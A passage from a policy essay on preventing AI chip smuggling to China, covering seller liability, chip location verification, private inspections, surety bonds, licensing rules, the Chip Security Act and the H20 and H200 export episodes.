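Gatekeeping can also fail. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes the "chronic failure" of American attempts to make employers enforce immigration law. Employers are supposed to confirm that their staff are allowed to work in the country, but some benefit from hiring people who aren't, much as a chip seller benefits from a front company's order. The article proposes rewarding informants and others who expose employers that neglect this duty. Rewards for reporting export violations could help expose negligent chip sellers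 in the same way.

Making a firm liable for violations can discourage it from looking for them. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman explained why in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), a study of companies whose employees break the law. A company that monitors its staff may deter some violations, but it also produces evidence that the government can use against it. If the fine is the same whether or not the company monitored, it may be better off not monitoring.

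A chip seller faces a similar problem. Suppose its checks miss one of the two front companies, but its files contain an email in which an employee wondered about the customer. If the email raises the chance of proving knowledge from one in ten to one in two, the expected fine on that order rises from $2.4 million to $12 million. Strict liability removes this danger because the government no longer has to prove knowledge, but a firm that uncovers a past diversion still has reason to keep quiet about it. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favoured reducing the penalty for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. American authorities already do this to some extent. For example, they fined but did not prosecute the foreign company that reported its own violations.

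Small resellers present a different problem because a company can lose no more than it owns. Once a fine exceeds a company's assets, raising it further doesn't change how the company behaves, so it takes less care than a richer company would. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a reseller has $5 million in assets and would earn $6 million by passing the $120 million order to a company it suspects is a front. If it could pay a $240 million fine, the deal would be unattractive once the chance of punishment exceeded 2.5 percent. But it can lose only its $5 million and the profit from the deal, so the deal remains attractive until that chance reaches about 55 percent. The owners can reduce their potential loss further by withdrawing the money before anyone investigates.

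This weakens proposals that make the last buyer in the supply chain responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, suggests recording who holds each advanced chip and making the latest holder responsible if the chip goes missing. This is useful because every firm would then want proof that it had passed the chip on properly. But the latest holder will often be a shell company with nothing to lose. A government can address this by collecting money before the sale, such as a deposit, or by also holding a richer supplier liable.

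The resellers close enough to notice a front company may therefore have too little money for a fine to deter them, while Nvidia and the large server makers could pay it but are several sales away from the buyer. Contracts can give the large firms influence over the resellers. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how regulators in other industries require large firms to police their business partners, by writing inspection rights into their contracts and putting pressure on partners that break the rules. If a server maker were liable for diversion, it could require its distributors to accept inspections and to police their resellers in the same way. A reseller that cared little about a fine might still care about losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

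### What the industry says

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his claim with the open sale of banned H100s in a Shenzhen market. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, found a thriving black market for Nvidia's B200 chip but no evidence that the company knew of the diversion. Nvidia told the newspaper that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", partly because it services only authorised products.

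Huang's statement is hard to reconcile with the charges prosecutors have since brought, but structural critics would expect the company not to know about diversion, since the law gives it little reason to find out. The company's remark about service also suggests that it can sometimes tell authorised products from smuggled ones when a customer asks for repairs. That would give it some means of detecting diversion, though only after the chips have arrived.

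A more serious reply is that no seller can follow its products through several resales. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* compares the distribution chain to a spider's web, and argues that tracking chips to the final user would cost too much and might drive away honest customers. Avellar and Grunewald partly agree. They think that following the paperwork for every chip is infeasible, and that document checks mainly help confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden buyers.

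But a seller doesn't need a complete paper trail if it can visit the data centre where the chips are supposed to be. A few hundred servers in one building are easier to check than a series of invoices. *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls for audits of chip firms' customers and "their customers' customers", and says that only regulatory threats and bad publicity will make the industry take compliance seriously. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise calls for chip producers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers, and for stricter and more consistently enforced requirements for intermediaries. The inspection estimate suggests that cost is a weak objection to checking large orders. A stronger objection is that a distributor may refuse to reveal its customers to a supplier that could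 sell to them directly.

Strict liability would also punish careful firms along with careless ones. In the example, a seller that checked every customer and missed one front company would still have a 10 percent chance of a $240 million fine. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, says that compliance requires many subjective judgements and that many of them will inevitably be wrong. A firm that expects to be fined for honest mistakes may stop selling to new customers in Malaysia, which would hurt legitimate data centres there. A defence for sellers that have made specified checks would reduce this danger, and BIS proposed a safe harbour in 2004 for this purpose. But firms may then make only the specified checks.

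Some of the cost would fall on buyers, who might turn to Chinese suppliers instead. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar conflict between security and competitiveness in limits on remote access. The cost depends on the measure. By Grunewald's estimate, inspections would add about 0.005 percent to the purchase price, too little to change many buyers' minds. A deposit of a fifth of the price would add 1 percent for each year the government held it, assuming 5 percent interest, or 200 times as much. Even that is small compared with the performance lead that Grunewald and Fist found Nvidia's best chips had over the best Chinese ones in 2025, but it would matter more as Chinese chips improved. Delays and intrusive questions may put off more buyers than the added price.

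Finally, making Nvidia responsible for its customers would give it more power over them. Van Loo warns that such duties, if badly designed, can create broad and unaccountable authority. When BIS refuses a company a licence, the company at least knows which agency made the decision. But a Malaysian data centre that lost its supplier because of a mistaken suspicion might never learn why, and would have few other places to buy comparable chips.

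## Building checks into the sale of chips

Holding Nvidia or a server maker liable for diversion achieves little if the company cannot trace its chips through several resales. Some proposals would make this tracing easier, while others would change the terms on which buyers obtain chips. Most would still leave work for investigators, because a check can show that chips are missing without showing who took them.

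### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose that a server in a known place sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 600 km. Light moves about a third more slowly through optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 400 km on an ordinary network. In general,

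maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The reply also has to come from the right chip. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which a chip can use to sign its replies so that another computer cannot answer in its place. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS, a more familiar way to locate a device, is too easy to fake and that its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

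A fast reply can rule out China, though it does not reveal the chip's exact location. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip in Hainan would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Any properly signed reply that arrives sooner must have come from outside China. The method is less useful near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, and a chip just inside China could answer a server in Hanoi as quickly as a chip elsewhere in northern Vietnam. Servers in more places would narrow down the location.

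Network traffic also delays honest replies, so the system has to allow extra time. According to *5G CATS*, each extra millisecond lets a smuggler hide a chip about 100 km further away. In the paper's simulations, almost all honest replies over ordinary 5G fell within a range of 39 milliseconds, which would leave nearly 4,000 km of uncertainty. The researchers propose building a faster 5G radio into the chip's package. This cut the range to 2.6 milliseconds, but they have only tested it in simulation.

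A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A delay would mean the chip could be anywhere in a huge area, which would look suspicious. The smuggler would do better to use unusually direct cables, take control of one of the trusted servers, or extract a chip's key and install it on a computer in an approved country. The key is inside the chip, so extracting it takes specialised equipment, and the smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that only state-backed groups could do this for thousands of chips. The protection would therefore be weaker against a buyer backed by the Chinese state.

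Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips cannot reply while they are switched off in transit or in a warehouse, and this is the main weakness of the checks. The Malaysian front company's 2,400 chips would have passed every check during their weeks in a rented data centre and then stopped replying. Ordinary breakdowns could not explain this. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year, which would be about 11 chips out of 2,400. Chips diverted before anyone switched them on would not reply at all, so a rule would also need a deadline for the first reply.

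Location verification would show BIS which chips had stopped replying and where they were last running, but investigators would still have to find out who moved them. It would not reveal whether a data centre in Malaysia was renting its chips to Chinese users.

Verifying chips' locations would cost little. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a version using only software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million to develop the chips' new built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers at $25,000 each. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google. Even $12.5 million is about a tenth of the value of the Malaysian front company's order.

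### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's main worry has been that foreign customers will not buy chips they distrust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products in 2025, the company said its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that neither belonged in a GPU. Critics of location verification have compared it to the Clipper Chip, an American government proposal from the 1990s that would have let officials read encrypted communications.

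Supporters reply that the trusted server gets only the chip's response time, and no information about the work the chip is doing. Burga told AI Frontiers that the system would not even reveal the chip's exact location. This is a good answer to the charge that location checks are a backdoor, but it does not cover proposals to disable chips that fail them. Under the *5G CATS* design, a chip could compute only while it held a short-lived permission, which it would renew by passing another check. A smuggled chip would soon stop working, so the design could prevent leakage as well as report it. But it would also be the kind of kill switch that Nvidia opposes, and a fault or a hacker could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

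The industry also questioned whether the technology would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the mandate, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could implement such tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

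Nvidia has since moved towards requiring the checks itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional chip-monitoring software that can indicate which country a chip is in. On November 30, 2026, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Congress, it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software to prove where their chips were, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Stepansky (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* that the software must also verify who is using the chips.

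This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and can remove it. Now that the software is compulsory, removing it would at least alert Nvidia to a possible problem. However, Nvidia would be policing its own customers, and the requirement would not cover a company that bought chips for its own use, because it would not be a neocloud. A law could cover every buyer and require sellers to report what they learn to BIS.

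### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create such a mandate. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. The original bill specifically required location verification and gave the government 180 days to put it into effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a weaker version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country, "to the maximum extent practicable".

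The committee's version lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals, inspections and statements by companies. Smugglers already provide false paperwork, so relying on companies' statements would add little to the current system. Rehman also criticises the text for describing inspections as "periodic", because a front company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

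Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on December 3, 2026. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

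The negotiated text of the defence bill came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among its contents. The bill had not yet become law, but the House could vote within days. If the final law follows the committee's approach, its effect will depend largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

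### Private inspectors

Inspectors can find some things that a signal would not reveal, such as a room full of servers that nobody has switched on. BIS has too few people to visit every data centre, so Grunewald and Onni Aarne, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose letting private firms do it. Importers of certain chips would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would make random visits, check the number of servers, examine a few of them closely and report suspected violations. Accounting firms, product-testing companies and new specialist firms could compete for the work.

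Grunewald and Aarne estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. If p is the chance that inspectors visit the chip's site in a given month, then

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.95

which makes p about 39 percent. If all sites were the same size, 70 visits would be enough to give this chance to about 180 sites, so each would have to hold about 5,600 chips. The table shows what the same 70 visits would achieve with smaller or larger sites, assuming that inspectors choose at random and notice any missing chips.

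| Chips at each site | Sites per million chips | Chance of a visit each month | Chance of a visit within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 1.4% | 8% |
| 2,400 | 417 | 17% | 67% |
| 5,600 | 179 | 39% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 70% | Over 99% |

The proposal can reach 95 percent because a few large sites hold most of the chips and inspectors would visit those sites more often. But that figure is an average across all chips, and chips at small sites would be much less likely to be inspected. A smuggler could exploit this by dividing a large order among several small data centres. Inspectors should therefore also consider how suspicious a site is. A new company with 2,400 chips and no history may deserve a visit sooner than an established operator with ten times as many.

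Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so the estimated annual cost of $2.5 million is about $3,000 per visit. That may pay for a local inspector to spend a day at a site, but not for thorough tests of many servers. Even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be only 0.05 percent of the chips' purchase price.

Private auditors could take over much of the routine checking BIS does now. Grunewald and Aarne think three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months and 6 to 14 could run it. Those employees would accredit the auditors and approve their inspection plans, but investigators would still have to follow up suspected violations.

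Six months is much longer than the few weeks the Malaysian front company kept its chips, so inspectors would often arrive after the chips had gone. They could still stop the company from placing a second order. The importer would also choose and pay the auditor, and might prefer one that asked few questions. BIS could penalise auditors that did not carry out their plans, but assigning auditors to importers at random would do more to remove the conflict of interest.

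Smugglers have also deceived inspectors by displaying dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and examining serial-number stickers for tampering. They also warn against checking only what companies have declared. International nuclear inspectors relied heavily on such checks in the 1980s and failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Inspection by video would be cheaper, but a smuggler could use AI to fake footage of a full data centre. An inspector can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video as less effective than a visit.

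They rate random return requests higher. BIS would choose chips by serial number and require their owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A front company that had sent half its chips to China would have about a one in a thousand chance of still having all ten chips chosen at random. BIS would need a registry of who owned which chips, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Honest owners would briefly lose the use of a few chips, although BIS could lend them replacements.

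The United States does not yet have an accreditation system for export auditors. BIS could create one by making audits a condition of export licences, or by waiving the licence requirement for buyers who hire an auditor.

### Bonds that buyers forfeit

Inspections would deter smugglers more if buyers automatically lost money when they failed one. Under a surety bond, a bank or insurer would promise to pay the government if the buyer could not account for its chips, and would then try to recover the money from the buyer. American customs already uses similar bonds for some temporary imports. The importer avoids paying duty but forfeits money if the goods do not leave the country on time.

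A broker who resold the $120 million order of 300 servers in China at a 30 percent markup would gain $36 million before expenses. If the government collected the bond on 90 percent of diverted orders, the bond would have to exceed $40 million to make the deal unprofitable on average. The $24 million deposit that could persuade a seller to check its customers would not deter this broker, who would lose $21.6 million of it on average and still come out $14.4 million ahead.

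The bond might cost an established company little. If the surety charged 1 percent a year, a $40 million bond would add $400,000 a year, or a third of a percent of the order's price. A surety would probably refuse to back a new company with no assets, or demand most of the $40 million as security, because it could not recover its money if the chips disappeared. This would make it much harder to buy chips through an empty shell company, and the surety would risk its own money if it misjudged a buyer.

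Bonds would work less well against buyers who badly wanted the chips. In the unusually profitable case described earlier, the smuggler charged about twice the normal price. At that markup, the gain from smuggling a $120 million order would be about $127 million, and the bond would have to be about $141 million to deter it, more than the servers cost. A buyer backed by the Chinese state might treat a smaller bond as part of the price.

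The government and the surety would also have to agree on what counted as a missing chip. A chip might be unaccounted for because it broke, its building burned down or its owner went bankrupt, and a surety facing a $40 million payment would have good reason to argue in court. Location checks and inspections could provide evidence of what happened. The bond would then impose a penalty without a full investigation, as the seller's deposit does, which makes it a closer substitute for investigators than location verification is. Bonds for AI chips are still only a proposal.

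### Selling only to authorised buyers

Normally, a company may buy controlled goods unless the rules require a licence or forbid the sale. Under an authorised-buyer system, nobody could buy advanced chips without the government's approval. A front company would have to show officials who owned it and where it would install the chips, so it could no longer rely on being unknown. BIS already runs a small scheme of this kind for data centres. According to Avellar and Grunewald, approved operators must keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year.

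Checking buyers would take up officials' time and delay honest customers. The system would depend on how well officials could assess buyers. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links to forbidden organisations, but it can miss a well-disguised owner if its data are incomplete. An approved buyer could also divert its chips later, so inspections would still be necessary.

In November 2026 the United States adopted part of this idea in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as BIS receives the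 required reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese users.

The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For example, a reseller in Malaysia now needs a licence to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre company and is strictly liable if it ships without one. Much of the initial work would therefore move from investigators to licensing officers, although someone would still have to catch resellers who ignored the rule. A front company that applied for a licence would have to lie to the government as well as to its supplier, giving investigators a document to check.

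The rule falls well short of a full authorised-buyer system. It mostly requires approval for particular transactions instead of creating a list of trusted buyers, and it exempts American companies whatever their record. The exemption makes some sense because American authorities can search these companies' offices and arrest their executives, but an American headquarters does not guarantee honesty. The owner of Earthmade Computer, which was based in California, faces smuggling charges.

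Smugglers may also move their business to countries that the rule does not cover. Taiwan is not among the five, although prosecutors say smugglers have used it as a transit point. BIS has said it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats may encourage cooperation, but each country added would give BIS more applications to review.

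A lighter measure would be to require anyone who resells advanced chips to notify BIS or the manufacturer of the new owner. This would place very little burden on honest companies, and inspectors would know where the chips should be. Smugglers would presumably not report their sales to China, but the registry would still list them as the owners. If the chips stopped responding or an inspector found them missing, investigators would know whom to question first. The registry would work best if it included sales between foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald think the United States would need other governments' cooperation for this, which some may not give.

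### Easier exports for more secure chips

BIS could make secure chips easier to export instead of requiring security features on every chip. Burga calls this conditional export controls. In rebuilding.tech's proposal, he applied it to an exception that would have let companies in many countries each import chips equivalent to up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He suggested reducing the limit to 200 in less trusted countries unless the chips had a new security certificate from BIS. Chips could qualify by allowing regular location checks, or by working less well in a forbidden place or for a forbidden purpose.

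A smuggler who wanted 100,000 ordinary chips in a year would then need 500 companies instead of 59. The smuggler could easily register the extra companies but would struggle to find suppliers and plausible addresses for all of them. An honest customer could keep the higher limit by buying certified chips, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to develop them.

Burga thinks a general mandate would be reasonable for location verification, because advanced chips already have most of what it requires. He prefers incentives for features that still need years of research, since a mandate could force companies to adopt them before they work. BIS offered an incentive in 2016, when it exempted some sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Major American cloud providers now advertise services that meet that standard.

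BIS would have difficulty deciding which chips are secure enough, because it would have to set requirements for technology that may not yet exist and it lacks the staff to test every design. Burga proposes making manufacturers prove that their security features work, for example by paying outside experts to attack them. BIS could withdraw a certificate if someone later found a way around the protection. He would not use the system to allow exports to China or Russia, because their governments might be able to defeat the features.

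Conditional controls could encourage companies to adopt tools that detect smuggling. The exception that Burga wanted to change disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the new licence requirement for five countries could serve the same purpose. BIS could exempt buyers there if their chips supported location checks or an accredited auditor inspected them. This would reward security more directly than exempting companies for having headquarters in the United States.

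## The case for supplying China legally, by sale or rental

Inspections, bonds and prosecutions make smuggling harder or riskier, whereas legal supply would make it less profitable. If a Chinese buyer could get the same chip from Nvidia, with repairs and support, a smuggler could not charge much more than Nvidia does. Even a small chance of punishment would then deter most smugglers.

### The argument for selling

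Supporters hope that sales will keep China dependent on American chips, partly because of software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write programs for CUDA, the company's software platform, and switching to another make of chip means rewriting and retesting that code. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) quotes the hope that Chinese developers will stay "addicted to the American technology stack". A ban might reduce that dependence, because customers who could no longer buy American chips would turn to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips will push China to improve its own and eventually weaken American leadership. Jensen Huang made a similar argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's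 share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but the Trump administration makes a similar case. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), officials have long argued that the United States will win the AI race by promoting exports of its technology. They expect sales of the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to raise American companies' market share while preserving the American lead in hardware.

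However, dependence is hard to use as leverage. It gives Washington influence only if Washington might stop the sales, and a Chinese company that fears a cutoff has good reason to prepare to switch to Huawei.

### The argument for renting

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim would rather American companies rent computing power to China than sell it chips. Their 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, argued that BIS could control rented computing more flexibly and precisely than exported chips. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that an American company has little say over who uses a chip once it has sold it. A company that rents out the chip can check whether the customer has links to the Chinese military, and can end its access at any time. Each renewal is also a chance to negotiate, whereas companies replace the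 chips they own only every three to four years. American firms would also earn money twice, first when Nvidia sold the chips to a cloud company and again when that company rented them out.

If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips and downloads the weights, it keeps the model after its access ends. The argument for renting also works best when the cloud provider is a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which has to obey American orders. A data centre operator in Malaysia may be slower to turn away a customer that provides half its revenue. Cloud providers have much the same incentive as chip sellers to avoid asking who their customers are, although they can observe a customer for years instead of judging a single order.

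### What happened when the H20 disappeared

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the export controls of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales, but reversed course in July. Nvidia and AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips, then agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that experts on security, economics and law reacted to the deal with disbelief.

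The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the restriction began. Supporters of legal supply can cite this as a sign that smugglers meet the demand when legal sales stop.

But the smugglers were mostly selling chips other than the H20. Their most popular chip was the B200, which is about 15 times as powerful on the measure BIS uses. The H20 is quite good at running finished models because its memory is fast, but a company that wanted B200s to train a large model would probably have wanted them even if it could buy H20s. The B200 was also new, so smuggling of it would probably have grown in those months anyway. Isolating the effect of the H20 restriction would require a comparable figure for the months before April.

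Nvidia told investors that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Even if every smuggled chip replaced H20s that a customer could no longer buy, smuggling offset only about an eighth of the lost sales by value. It probably offset a larger share of the lost computing power, since a B200 provides more computing power per dollar than an H20. Still, the restriction seems to have reduced the total that China received.

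The return of the H20 could have completed the test, because smuggling should have fallen after July if legal supply reduces it. However, Chinese authorities questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so legal supply did not fully recover. Any change in smuggling would therefore be hard to interpret. It could have continued because buyers still could not get H20s freely, or fallen because Chinese companies were also renting chips abroad and buying more from Huawei. The episode does show that legal supply requires Beijing's consent as well as Washington's.

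### The H200 rule

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the new policy, officials decide case by case on applications that they would previously have presumed to deny. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is over the limit.

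An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use. If the Chinese buyer will rent them out, the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must describe how it will screen those users, and may not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

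The volume cap limits exports of each product to half the total processing power that American customers have received from that product since its launch. If they had received one million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore apparently no allowance. The cap discourages companies from designing chips to fall just below a threshold, but it does not limit China's total computing power, because each new qualifying product gets its own allowance.

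Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the country before going to China, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff that the White House imposed separately. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but not on imports.

The tariff makes it harder for legal sales to undercut smugglers. At a normal price of $25,000, a chip would cost a Chinese buyer $31,250 if Nvidia passed on the whole tariff. A smuggled one would cost $32,500 at the median markup that Grunewald and Fist found. Competition from legal chips would reduce the smuggler's gain per chip only from $7,500 to about $6,250. Some buyers would pay slightly more for a legal chip to get Nvidia's support, but legal chips would be much more attractive without the tariff. Legal H200s would also have little effect on the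 market for smuggled Blackwells, which buyers in China cannot readily get under licence.

Legal sales would still require enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and is hard to enforce. If a licensed buyer in Shanghai lends its chips to a military laboratory, the chips don't cross a border, so customs officers have no chance to notice. BIS has struggled to carry out inspections in China, so it would depend heavily on what the buyer told the exporter.

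### Many licences, few deliveries

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records. The approvals in the table cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include both Nvidia and AMD chips.

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| *of which for Tencent* | *150,000* |
| *of which for Alibaba* | *75,000* |
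| *of which for Baidu* | *43,000* |
| *of which for BYD* | *4,000* |
| ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received by mid-August 2026 | about 20,000 |

All four named buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), although some recipients joined the list only after BIS approved their licences. The figures for Baidu and BYD come from AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

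BIS has approved far more AI chips for China than companies there have received. US records mark the licences, which cover more than 879,000 chips, as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, and a few other companies expected similar shipments (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). Together, the two companies had received about 2 percent of the number BIS had approved.

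Beijing was the main cause of the shortfall. It issued import licences case by case and required companies to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that America allowed them to buy, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American reluctance does not explain the shortfall. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

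It is hard to satisfy both governments' rules. BIS reviews H200 applications case by case only if the user is in China or Macau, and still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. But Beijing wants most of the chips to stay off the mainland. Hong Kong might satisfy both, because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it has little room for large data centres.

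So few H200s had arrived by August that the policy could hardly have reduced smuggling or greatly increased China's computing power. It has been a better test of the claim about dependence. When Washington offered better chips than Chinese companies could make, Beijing restricted how many those companies could import, which suggests it cares more about building its own industry than about getting the most computing power right away.

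### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

For about a year, Chinese companies may have been able to buy even better chips without smugglers. The 2023 chip rules already required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and the AI Diffusion Rule also covered such sales. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not make clear whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

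On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance saying that sales to Chinese subsidiaries required a licence. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was clarifying requirements that had existed since 2023, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig also concludes that the requirement had remained in force. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by Jack Burnham, calls the confusion a loophole. If the bureau is right, companies that sold to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law, even if they thought the Commerce Department had suspended the requirement.

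Clear rules mattered more for these sales than extra agents, because the sales required no front company or false address. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could order Blackwell chips in its own name and install them where it said it would. Investigators would have found no lies, and an exporter that had relied on the May 2025 announcement would have a sympathetic defense in court.

The bureau's guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had. Burnham wants the bureau to start revoking that access and Congress to investigate how many chips were involved. Orders from Southeast Asia surged during the year, but many companies were building data centres there. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips went to Chinese-owned ones. Without that number, it is also impossible to tell whether easier purchases abroad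 reduced smuggling into China.

### Renting chips in other countries

Renting was even simpler, because BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not legally import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Indonesia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the example of INF Tech, a Chinese company that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

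King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China could already be adding more than 60 percent to its AI computing power by renting even a modest share of American cloud computing. The estimate is of what is possible, since cloud companies do not publish what their Chinese customers rent.

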